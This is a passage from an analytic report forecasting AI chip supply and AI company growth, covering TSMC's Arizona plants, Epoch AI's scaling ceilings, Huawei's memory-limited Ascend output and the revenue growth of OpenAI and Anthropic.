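chance of being enough. An AI company that loses nine times as much from a missing chip as from an idle one would want 90%. Customers can narrow the difference by paying in advance, which moves part of the risk to them.

TSMC has also been cautious. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, its investment grew by about 15% a year between 2014 and 2023, and its wafer capacity by 8%. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that TSMC normally stopped adding capacity to a process once output had peaked, but no longer does. It is investing $60–64 billion in 2026, up from an average of about $34 billion a year over the previous three years. Most of the plants it is funding with this money will open in 2027 or later.

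### TSMC in Arizona

In May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Phoenix, Arizona, due to start production in 2024. TSMC had made nearly all its advanced chips in Taiwan until then, so it had to transfer skills as well as machines to Arizona.

| Plant | First date for volume production | Revised date | Actual or latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2024 | 2025 | Late 2024 |
| Second | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | Third quarter of 2027 |
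| Third | By 2030 | – | 2028 at the earliest |

The first plant met its original date after TSMC had publicly given up on doing so, though it is often described as late. When TSMC announced the delay in July 2023, its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers who could install the specialised equipment. TSMC wanted to bring in technicians from Taiwan. Local building unions disputed that Americans lacked the skills, and the two sides reached an agreement only that December. Wei later said that permits took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. TSMC was negotiating for subsidies during much of this period, so it had an interest in stressing how hard it was to build in America. It also linked the second plant's date to government support. In late 2024 it secured up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans.

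TSMC relied heavily on experienced staff. It sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training, and in August 2024 The New York Times reported that about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan. That was about five times the average expatriate share at the Japanese firms Tan and Mahoney studied, so TSMC was unlikely to run short of people who could train newcomers. It now employs over 3,500 people in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026).

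The results have been good. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that the share of usable chips in Phoenix was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. This was a company claim about early production, and the plant was using a process TSMC had already debugged in Taiwan. But *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the plant was contributing to profits by July 2026. Apple expects the plant to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026 (Trading Center, *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*, 2026).

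Later plants also seem to be getting from their first machines to volume production faster. The first plant took about two years. TSMC started moving machines into the second in autumn 2026 and plans to begin volume production within a year. Chen expects machines to arrive at the third in September 2027, so a similar interval would put its first output in mid-2028. That agrees with the date in 周 (2026), *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, but the intervals for the second and third plants are still plans.

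TSMC's total commitment in Arizona has grown to $265 billion, for ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. Most of this capacity has only been announced. TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase on 4 December 2026. By Wei's figures, a plant started then would open between late 2028 and late 2029 and need another year or two to raise output, so it will add little before 2030.

### Epoch's ceilings for 2030

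Epoch's August 2024 study of AI scaling estimated four separate ceilings on how large a training run, the computation that produces an AI model, could be by 2030. It measured size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train.

| Constraint | Supply available to one developer | Largest training run, FLOP |
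|---|---|---|
| Power, across several sites | 2–45 GW | $2\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ |
| Latency | – | $3\times10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Software divides text, images or sound into small pieces called tokens. Latency matters because each training step has to finish before the next starts, and more chips cannot remove that wait. Epoch concluded that a training run of about $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably run short first, followed by chips.

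It is too early to score Epoch's forecast for 2030, but we can already check its assumptions about chips. Epoch expected production to grow by 30–100% a year and cited TSMC's plan to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026. That plan would have raised capacity from about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 87,000 two years later, about a third below the current estimate. Actual growth was near the top of Epoch's range. Epoch was also right that packaging and memory would limit output before wafers did, though wafers have become scarce sooner than its main scenario assumed.

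### The compute forecast in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. Its supplement on computing power, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that the world's stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year. Dean expected packaging and memory production to double each year, then reduced that to 1.65 because newer chips are harder to make. Computing power per unit of chip area would grow by a factor of 1.35, and

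$$1.65 \times 1.35 \approx 2.2.$$

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. A forecaster can estimate 2026 sales from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate and continued to do so, companies would have sold 12 million of the 20 million in 2025 and would sell $12 \times 2.5 = 30$ million more in 2026.

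| End of year | AI 2027 forecast, millions | Sold, millions | Running, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | about 20 | about 16 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 50 | about 40 |
| 2027 | 100 | – | – |

The last column assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. The forecast has been close so far on either count, and if anything slightly low.

A second estimate of 2026 sales starts from Nvidia's expected output. Epoch's report on Huawei forecasts that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents, in 2026. That conversion probably takes account of very low-precision arithmetic, which makes Nvidia's B300 chip equal to about 3.4 H100s. Epoch's sales data use 8-bit arithmetic, which makes it equal to only 2.5. On the 8-bit measure, Nvidia's output could be as low as 17 million. Nvidia has recently supplied 60–70% of the world total, so total sales would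 be about 25–38 million, which fits the figure of 30 million.

Dean was less accurate about wafers. He thought they were very unlikely to limit production before 2028, and he expected AI chips to use at most about 40% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre capacity in 2027. SemiAnalysis's 86% covers only 3-nanometre wafers, so the two shares are not directly comparable, but customers were already short of those wafers in 2026. The forecast of total computing power was still accurate because packaging capacity grew quickly and TSMC gave AI customers priority. That accuracy is not evidence for the scenario's claims about what AI systems would do with the chips.

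Simple extrapolation would have done worse. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* put growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, an average that included 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Extrapolating from 12 million in 2025 at that average rate gives 40 million for 2026 and 131 million for 2027, compared with 30 million and 75 million at the later rate.

### How much computing power is possible by the end of 2028

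Wei's construction times make two years a natural limit for a detailed forecast. A chip plant begun in 2027 will produce almost nothing before 2029, so the plants already under way, plus conversions of older lines, cap output until then. The estimates below multiply 2026 sales of 30 million H100-equivalents by the growth in chip area and by the growth in computing power per unit of area.

| Case | Yearly growth factor | Sold in 2027, millions | Sold in 2028, millions | Total sold by end of 2028, millions |
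|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.45 × 1.2 = 1.74 | 52 | 91 | 193 |
| Middle | 1.65 × 1.35 = 2.23 | 67 | 149 | 266 |
| High | 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 | 81 | 219 | 350 |

The low case takes its 45% from an analyst firm's HBM production forecast, which Epoch cited in 2024, and assumes that chip designs improve more slowly than usual. The middle case uses Dean's rates. The high case extends TSMC's packaging plan by a year and assumes that new chips improve about as fast as Dean expected for 2027. The total sold would grow roughly four- to sevenfold in two years. Uncertainty about 2026 sales widens the range for 2028 alone to about 75–275 million.

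The high case would strain wafer supply. At 180,000 wafers a month, 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output is about 1.9 million a year. If AI demand then grew by 80%, AI chips would need 3.3 million wafers in 2028, almost all the 3- and 2-nanometre capacity TSMC expected to have at the end of 2026. The plants due in 2027 and 2028 would have to open on time, or phone makers would have to give up most of their share.

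All three cases assume that customers keep buying and that nothing stops production in Taiwan. An earthquake, a blockade or a collapse in AI investment could push output below the low case. Chips also need buildings and power to run, so the number in use could fall further behind the number sold.

After 2028 the range widens quickly. If the low and high rates continued, sales in 2030 would be 275 million or 1.6 billion, a sixfold difference compared with 2.4-fold in 2028. The rates also become less certain. Dean expected growth in chip production to fall from 65% to about 25% a year once wafers became the limit. But new plants could raise growth, and companies still have time to start ones that would open by 2030. Elon Musk's planned Terafab chip complex is due to start volume production in late 2028, though Musk calls the schedule very uncertain.

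Longer lead times may also slow investment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies prefer to expand in steps and check the results before paying for the next one. Computing power grows 3.2-fold a year if each tenfold step takes two years, but only 2.2-fold if it takes three. Suppliers will have to start building most of the plants that matter for 2030 by the end of 2027, so construction starts over the next year should narrow the range considerably.

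## Huawei's production of AI chips

US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and stop Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC. China's largest domestic supplier of AI chips is Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company that calls its AI chips Ascend. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chip maker, produces their logic dies. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only recently begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

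Huawei announces the specifications and launch dates of future chips, but not how many it makes. Outsiders therefore look for the scarcest input and estimate how many chips it allows. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis concluded that this input was memory. They calculated that China could make enough logic dies for more than five million of Huawei's 910C chips in 2026 if it had the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them.

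### From memory wafers to finished chips

Epoch AI built its 2026 model of Huawei's output around the same bottleneck. In simplified form, the number of chips that a supply of HBM allows is

$$N = \frac{W \times s \times g}{m},$$

where $W$ is the number of memory wafers, $s$ Huawei's share of them, $g$ the gigabytes of working memory that each wafer yields, and $m$ the gigabytes in each chip.

The wafer figures come from SemiAnalysis, which estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would start 30,000 a month in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. A forecaster who took 30,000 as the average for 2026 would get 360,000 wafers for the year. Epoch instead treats it as an exit rate, which CXMT reaches only in December. It also allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished chip, so wafers started after July do not count towards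 2026. If CXMT's rate rises in a straight line, it reaches about 19,600 a month by the end of July, and the wafers started from January to July number

$$\frac{5{,}000 + 19{,}600}{2} \times 7 \approx 86{,}000.$$

The last five months of 2025 add at most 25,000. Epoch says the two adjustments together cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four, which would leave about 90,000 wafers. The same capacity figure can therefore imply 240,000 chips or nearly a million, depending on how the forecaster interprets its date.

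Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for memory. Epoch adds a smaller producer, XMC, which makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. That brings Huawei's supply to roughly 76,000 wafers.

The HBM goes into the Ascend 950DT, which comes with 96 or 144 gigabytes. Epoch assumes the smaller version, because CXMT can probably mass-produce stacks of eight memory dies but not yet twelve. With the larger version, the same amount of memory would supply a third fewer chips.

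Yield is the hardest number to check. The model's estimate of 240,000 chips implies about three chips per wafer. Each chip needs 32 memory dies, in four stacks of eight, so each wafer would supply about 100 usable dies, though it has room for several hundred. Heavy losses are plausible in a new process, since one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of being good, only 66% of stacks work. But outsiders do not know CXMT's yield, and if it were twice as high, Huawei could make twice as many chips with CXMT's memory.

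### The four sources of memory in 2026

Huawei also had foreign memory in stock. The US government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to China between those dates, out of a total of 13 million that China accumulated.

Epoch assumes that 80% of these, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used them in about 300,000 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. If 80% of chips survive packaging, that took

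$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 4 + 610{,}000 \times 8}{0.8} = 7.6 \text{ million stacks}.$$

The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 had left enough of the stockpile unused for 150,000 more, bringing the total to 430,000.

This remainder is sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between two large numbers. If Huawei had received 90% of the stockpile, 4.1 million stacks would be left, enough for 410,000 chips instead of 280,000. The smuggling figure is even less reliable because Epoch derives it from unusual jumps in the sales of two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the result highly speculative.

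Huawei's largest source of memory for AI chips is CXMT's supply of a slower alternative to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR to use. This memory is probably similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already made in volume. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported a target of about 750,000 of these chips for 2026.

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
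|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 870,000 |

Epoch's own total is 880,000, and the difference comes from rounding. Huawei's output is a quarter of what Epoch expects from Nvidia by number of chips, but less than 4% of Nvidia's expected 23 million when measured in H100-equivalents. At the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, including an Nvidia output of only 17 million, the share reaches 6%.

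### Output from Chinese HBM alone

Epoch's other main result, that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, counts only chips that use HBM from CXMT and XMC. It leaves out the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR. On that basis Huawei makes about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's output, and about a million in 2028, roughly 1%.

If CXMT supplied the memory for the 950PR, about 990,000 of the 1.5 million chips in 2026 used Chinese memory of some kind. Those chips amount to 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2% of Nvidia's output, so 1% may be too low as a limit on what China can make with its own memory.

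The share from Chinese HBM rises slowly even though CXMT's HBM production grows quickly, because Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch separates the gap into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. In 2028 the figures are 11 and 9, so the overall gap is

$$73 \times 2.7 \approx 200 \text{ in 2026}, \qquad 11 \times 9 \approx 100 \text{ in 2028}.$$

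By 2028, more memory alone would no longer close most of the gap. The second factor depends partly on how much memory Nvidia's main chip will carry that year. Epoch assumes 256 gigabytes, while reports have ranged from 192 to about 1,000. With 512 gigabytes per chip, Nvidia could make only half as many chips from the same memory, and Huawei's share would be about 2%. Throughout Epoch's widest range, the gap is still more than 20-fold.

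Epoch also estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could sell it, its output would rise to 11 million H100-equivalents, about 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and would be several hundred times the amount in the chips smuggled in 2026.

Epoch made a rougher calculation for 2030, using optimistic assumptions. It assumed that by the end of that year Chinese firms would start two million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. If Nvidia doubled its output between 2028 and 2030, Huawei would make 6–9% as much as Nvidia in 2030. Epoch also assumed that Huawei would make a single type of chip, whose specifications Huawei had not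 published.

### How earlier forecasts compare

Several forecasters published forecasts of Huawei's AI chip production for 2025, and some for 2026. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, collected several of these forecasts and added two scenarios of his own. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* relays Bloomberg's account of Huawei's plan for 2026.

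| Forecast | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (Chinese HBM only) |
| Huawei's plan, as reported in 2025 | – | about 600,000 (910C only) |
| McGuire's median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
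| McGuire's high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Later estimates | 800,000–812,000 | about 1.5 million |

The figures in the last row are also estimates. The 812,000 comes from the market research firm IDC, as reported in Dir.bg's *Nvidia губи Китай* and HWSW's *Megcsipkedték a kínai gyártók az Nvidiát a helyi piacon*, and the 800,000 comes from Epoch. Analysts still disagree even about 2024. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of 200,000 chips that year, while Patel and colleagues counted 507,000.

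IDC's data support a figure near 1.5 million chips for 2026. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, give 572,000 for the first half, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. If the second half exceeds the first by as much as it did in 2025, the year's total will be up to about 1.55 million. Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C by September, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At the standard size of 384 chips each, those systems would contain more than 384,000 chips.

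Huawei's revenue fits the estimates of 800,000 chips less well. Tom's Hardware puts its AI chip sales at $7.5 billion in 2025. At about $16,000 each, the price Blablová and Rahman give for the older 910B, that would pay for fewer than 470,000 chips. Huawei may have given large discounts or kept many chips for its own data centres, or the estimates may be too high.

If they are roughly right, the official forecast was too low by a factor of four. But the department was forecasting what China would make, and many Ascends sold in 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. An official could have judged Chinese factories correctly and still have badly underestimated Huawei's sales. Patel and colleagues did better because they counted stocks of these parts, including 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for Huawei in breach of the controls. That was enough for 800,000 910Bs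 and 1.05 million 910Cs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

Their forecast of how many chips Chinese HBM would support in 2026 was fairly accurate. They expected 250,000–300,000, and Epoch now estimates 240,000, though it relies on SemiAnalysis's wafer figures. But they also concluded that without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. They thought the foreign memory would run out by the end of 2025, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei then planned to use slower memory in half of its 2026 chips, which changed the amount of HBM per chip in the bottleneck formula.

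Such errors have little effect on the comparison with Nvidia. McGuire's high case for 2025, which he called very aggressive, turned out to be about right, and the current estimate for 2026 is halfway between his two cases. But even in his high case, he put Huawei at no more than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, close to Epoch's result. With a gap of about 25-fold, Huawei would still be far behind even if its output were twice the estimate.

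Many of the people who publish these numbers favor particular US policies. McGuire argues for keeping or tightening the export controls, as do Patel and colleagues. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell in China and has said the country is "right behind us". He also said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, but IDC put it at 34% in the first half of 2026, ahead of Huawei's 28%. Huawei claims to outsell Nvidia in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that the company gave no figures.

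### The Horinger data centre

Satellite images provide a check that doesn't depend on memory wafers. Huawei owns the AI chips at a campus in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the campus's computing power mainly from its cooling equipment, the method also used for the American sites.

| Date | Buildings running | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
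| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 141,000 |

The campus should therefore gain about 85,000 H100-equivalents during 2026, a tenth of Huawei's estimated output for the year. That share is plausible for one large site, but so is a fifth, which is what the campus would receive if Huawei made half as many chips. The images are better evidence against a very low total. If Huawei had made only the 120,000 H100-equivalents that use Chinese HBM, the campus would have taken about 70% of them, and Huawei also had large orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

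This check is only partly independent because the images show roofs, cooling towers and parked cars, but not which chips are inside. Epoch assumes that the existing buildings contain 910Bs and 910Cs. For the fifth building, it multiplies a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the wider district. Some chips installed in 2026 may also date from 2025.

The weaker chips at Horinger use more power to provide the same computing capacity. The site's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's Abilene campus should need about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, even with cooling included.

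### Do these models underrate China?

Forecasts for 2025 were too low, mostly because China had hidden stocks of HBM, and there may be more of them. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* argued that China had time to stockpile because Washington had signalled the HBM ban for nine months, and that SMIC could make millions of Ascends even if only 20% of its dies worked. But Huawei can use each HBM stack only once. On Epoch's assumptions, another million stacks would supply 100,000 910Cs, or about 0.3% of Nvidia's output in 2026. To add four percentage points, Huawei would need a secret reserve about as large as China's entire known stockpile.

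Substitute memory is a more serious objection, because Huawei has already used it at scale. Epoch replies that it limits what the chip can do. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with four for the 950DT. It is suited to processing a prompt but is at a disadvantage in generating the answer, which requires fetching far more data from memory. Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no more chips of this kind, but this is weak evidence that it won't make them, since a shortage of HBM could make it change its plans again. Even so, if Huawei made two million such chips in 2028, each as powerful as an H100, its total would be about three million H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's.

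Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, and its Atlas 950 design links up to 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Tests by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, suggest that H100-equivalents understate the newest Ascend's performance. 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reported that the 950DT ran DeepSeek's model at 30–40% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, slightly faster than an H200. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, so the 950DT did about twice as well as its rating of 0.51 H100-equivalents implies. The comparison drew on separate published tests, so the conditions may have differed.

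Linking chips can make better use of them but doesn't increase their number, and messages between distant chips in a very large system can be delayed in shared parts of the network. Training a model is harder than running a finished one. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Even if better systems and software doubled the value of every chip Huawei made in 2026, its share would still be under 8%.

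State support has enlarged the industry. A government fund invested $2 billion in CXMT, and Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SMIC aims to raise its advanced output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. Most of this expansion relieves a shortage of logic dies, but memory was the limit on Ascend output in 2026. The extra logic capacity will matter more once memory is plentiful, and SMIC will then need better yields. Blablová and Rahman reported yields below 50% in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC.

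Low yields also influence the design of the chips. If 70% of dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same density of defects implies a yield of

$$0.7^{A/137}$$

for a die of area $A$. That is about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. The 70% is Epoch's illustrative figure for a phone chip, but the pattern probably explains why Huawei's new chip has less arithmetic power than its old one. Huawei plans to get round the limits of its factories by stacking one logic die on another, though not in an Ascend before 2030.

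The last objection is that China has expanded other industries, such as solar power, faster than outsiders forecast. But solar panel makers could buy their machines freely, while export controls cover some of the equipment for HBM. Epoch's baseline also already assumes that CXMT's HBM wafers will rise from 5,000 a month to 100,000 in three years. That is growth of 2.7 times a year, compared with the 1.8 times that TSMC plans for packaging, and CXMT could fall short of it as easily as exceed it. The buildings at Horinger have each taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, no faster than in the United States.

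Huawei has moved quickly on design. In September 2026 it brought forward the first version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters to early 2027. But Peddie (2026) points out in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei also admitted supply could not keep up with demand. An earlier launch adds little to total output if the new chip has to draw on the same HBM supply as the old one. In December, some companies that had ordered the 950DT in the previous two months faced a wait until the second half of 2027.

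## The revenue and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic

Huawei's memory supply limits how many AI chips it can make. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, face a looser limit because they sell access to AI models and rent most of the computing power that runs them. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in 2025, and it will rise about elevenfold in 2026 even if the last quarter brings no growth. Forecasters could not have predicted such growth from the usual base rates for companies.

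### How fast companies usually grow

*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) records how fast sales grew, after inflation, at the world's 1,000 most valuable listed companies between 1950 and 2015. It sorts the companies by their starting sales in 2015 dollars, because large companies tend to grow more slowly. The last four columns show the share of companies whose sales grew by an average of more than 45% a year over each period.

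| Starting sales | Median one-year growth | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 12.1% | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $700 million–1.25 billion | 7.1% | 6.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| $3–4.5 billion | 5.4% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| $7–12 billion | 4.3% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Over $25 billion | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

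The columns for longer periods leave out companies that disappeared before the period ended, mostly through mergers, so they somewhat overstate a company's chances at the start of the period.

Their worked example is Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped in February 2015 to increase sales by 50% a year for a decade, from an expected $6 billion. No company of that size had managed even 35%. Musk's goal implied sales of about $346 billion in 2025, and Tesla reached about $95 billion, so a forecaster using the base rate would have been right to rule out the goal. But a forecaster who assumed the median growth rate would have predicted only about $12 billion after adding inflation. That forecast would have been too low by a factor of eight, a larger error than Musk's, which was too high by a factor of less than four.

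The tables also put every company that grew faster than 45% in one category, whether its sales rose by half or tenfold, so a forecaster judging OpenAI needs a list of the extreme cases. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found four American companies in fifty years whose revenue had grown from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years without relying mainly on acquisitions. They were Google, Uber, the gas exporter Cheniere and the vaccine maker Moderna, and OpenAI was about to become the fifth.

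OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, according to a press report. No company on the list had grown that fast. Tesla and Meta, the fastest American companies to achieve the same growth, took seven years, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. Only three companies with more than $10 billion in sales had more than doubled them in a single year, and Nvidia had done it twice. Epoch concluded that, judging by these precedents, OpenAI would "probably not" meet its projection. Epoch searched for cases largely with AI chatbots and spot-checked the results by hand, so it may have missed some.

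### Run rates and annual revenue

Companies that grow this fast usually report a run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. The figures below come from the companies, press reports, OpenAI's finance chief as quoted by Fortune (2026), and two Epoch AI publications, *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) and *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

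| Date | Company | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | $2 billion | Compiled by Epoch AI |
| 2024 | OpenAI | about $6 billion | Company statement |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | $13 billion | Compiled by Epoch AI |
| 2025 | OpenAI | over $20 billion | Company statement |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | over $25 billion | Compiled by Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | near $70 billion | Unnamed sources, Axios |
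| Start of 2025 | Anthropic | about $1 billion | Company statement |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | about $9 billion | Compiled by Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | over $47 billion | Compiled by Epoch AI |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | over $65 billion | One unnamed source, Reuters |

The $70 billion figure for OpenAI is the least reliable. Press reports in August put its run rate at just over $40 billion, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the higher number. Even so, OpenAI passed $25 billion in February and $40 billion in August, so it has probably beaten the $30 billion it projected for 2026. Its 2028 target now looks more likely than Epoch's list of precedents suggested.

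Fortune, citing one unnamed person, reports a more ambitious OpenAI projection of more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030. Reaching that from $13 billion in 2025 would require growth of about 85% a year for five years. Only one in a thousand companies of that size had averaged even 45% a year.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it filed a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. The 2025 total is about half the $9 billion run rate at the end of that year. If the run rate had risen linearly from $1 billion to $9 billion during the year, revenue would have been $5 billion. If it had risen at a constant percentage rate, revenue would have been $3.6 billion. The actual figure lies between the two, which makes the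 run rates credible.

Revenue then reached $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year. The next table converts each year's starting revenue to 2015 dollars so that this growth can be compared with the right size group in the reference class.

| Year | Revenue the year before | Companies of that size that grew more than 45% | Anthropic's growth |
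|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $41 million | 15.1% | 9-fold |
| 2025 | $386 million | 15.1% | 12-fold |
| 2026, if the fourth quarter equals the third | $4.59 billion | 4.0% | 11-fold |

By run rate, Anthropic began 2025 in the $700 million to $1.25 billion group, where 6.1% of companies grew more than 45% in a year. Growth of 45% a year would have taken a company from $1 billion to less than $2 billion by the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic reached $68 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since most companies in the book were mature and Anthropic sold its first product in 2023. But Epoch's search included young companies, and of the four it found, only Moderna grew as abruptly, when the pandemic created demand for its vaccine in 2021.

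Anthropic's managers did not expect such fast growth either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a rate of about eightyfold a year, according to the French technology site Clubic. At that rate usage triples in a quarter, while the plan allowed for it to grow by a factor of 1.8. If usage started the year level with the plan, three months later it was about 70% above the planned level.

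### What slower growth would look like

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in each of the previous two. The company also returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Nobody outside the company knows why growth slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests that rivals' models had improved relative to Anthropic's, that customers were concerned about how long it kept their data, and that business use may dip in summer. All three would reduce demand. A shortage of computing power would also have slowed growth, and the quarterly totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

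Even growth of 47% a quarter multiplies revenue 4.6-fold in a year. For a 2027 forecast, Anthropic's current revenue is better evidence than the base rate for companies with sales over $25 billion, 1.9% of which grew more than 45% in a year. If Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter level until the end of 2027, its 2027 total will still be 35% higher than its 2026 total, because revenue was much lower in early 2026. Growth of more than 45% would therefore need only a modest further rise. The base rate becomes more useful for 2029 or 2030, when today's run rate will matter less. Anthropic's revenue could also fall, since customers pay by use and the five largest supply about a quarter of it.

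### What gave way

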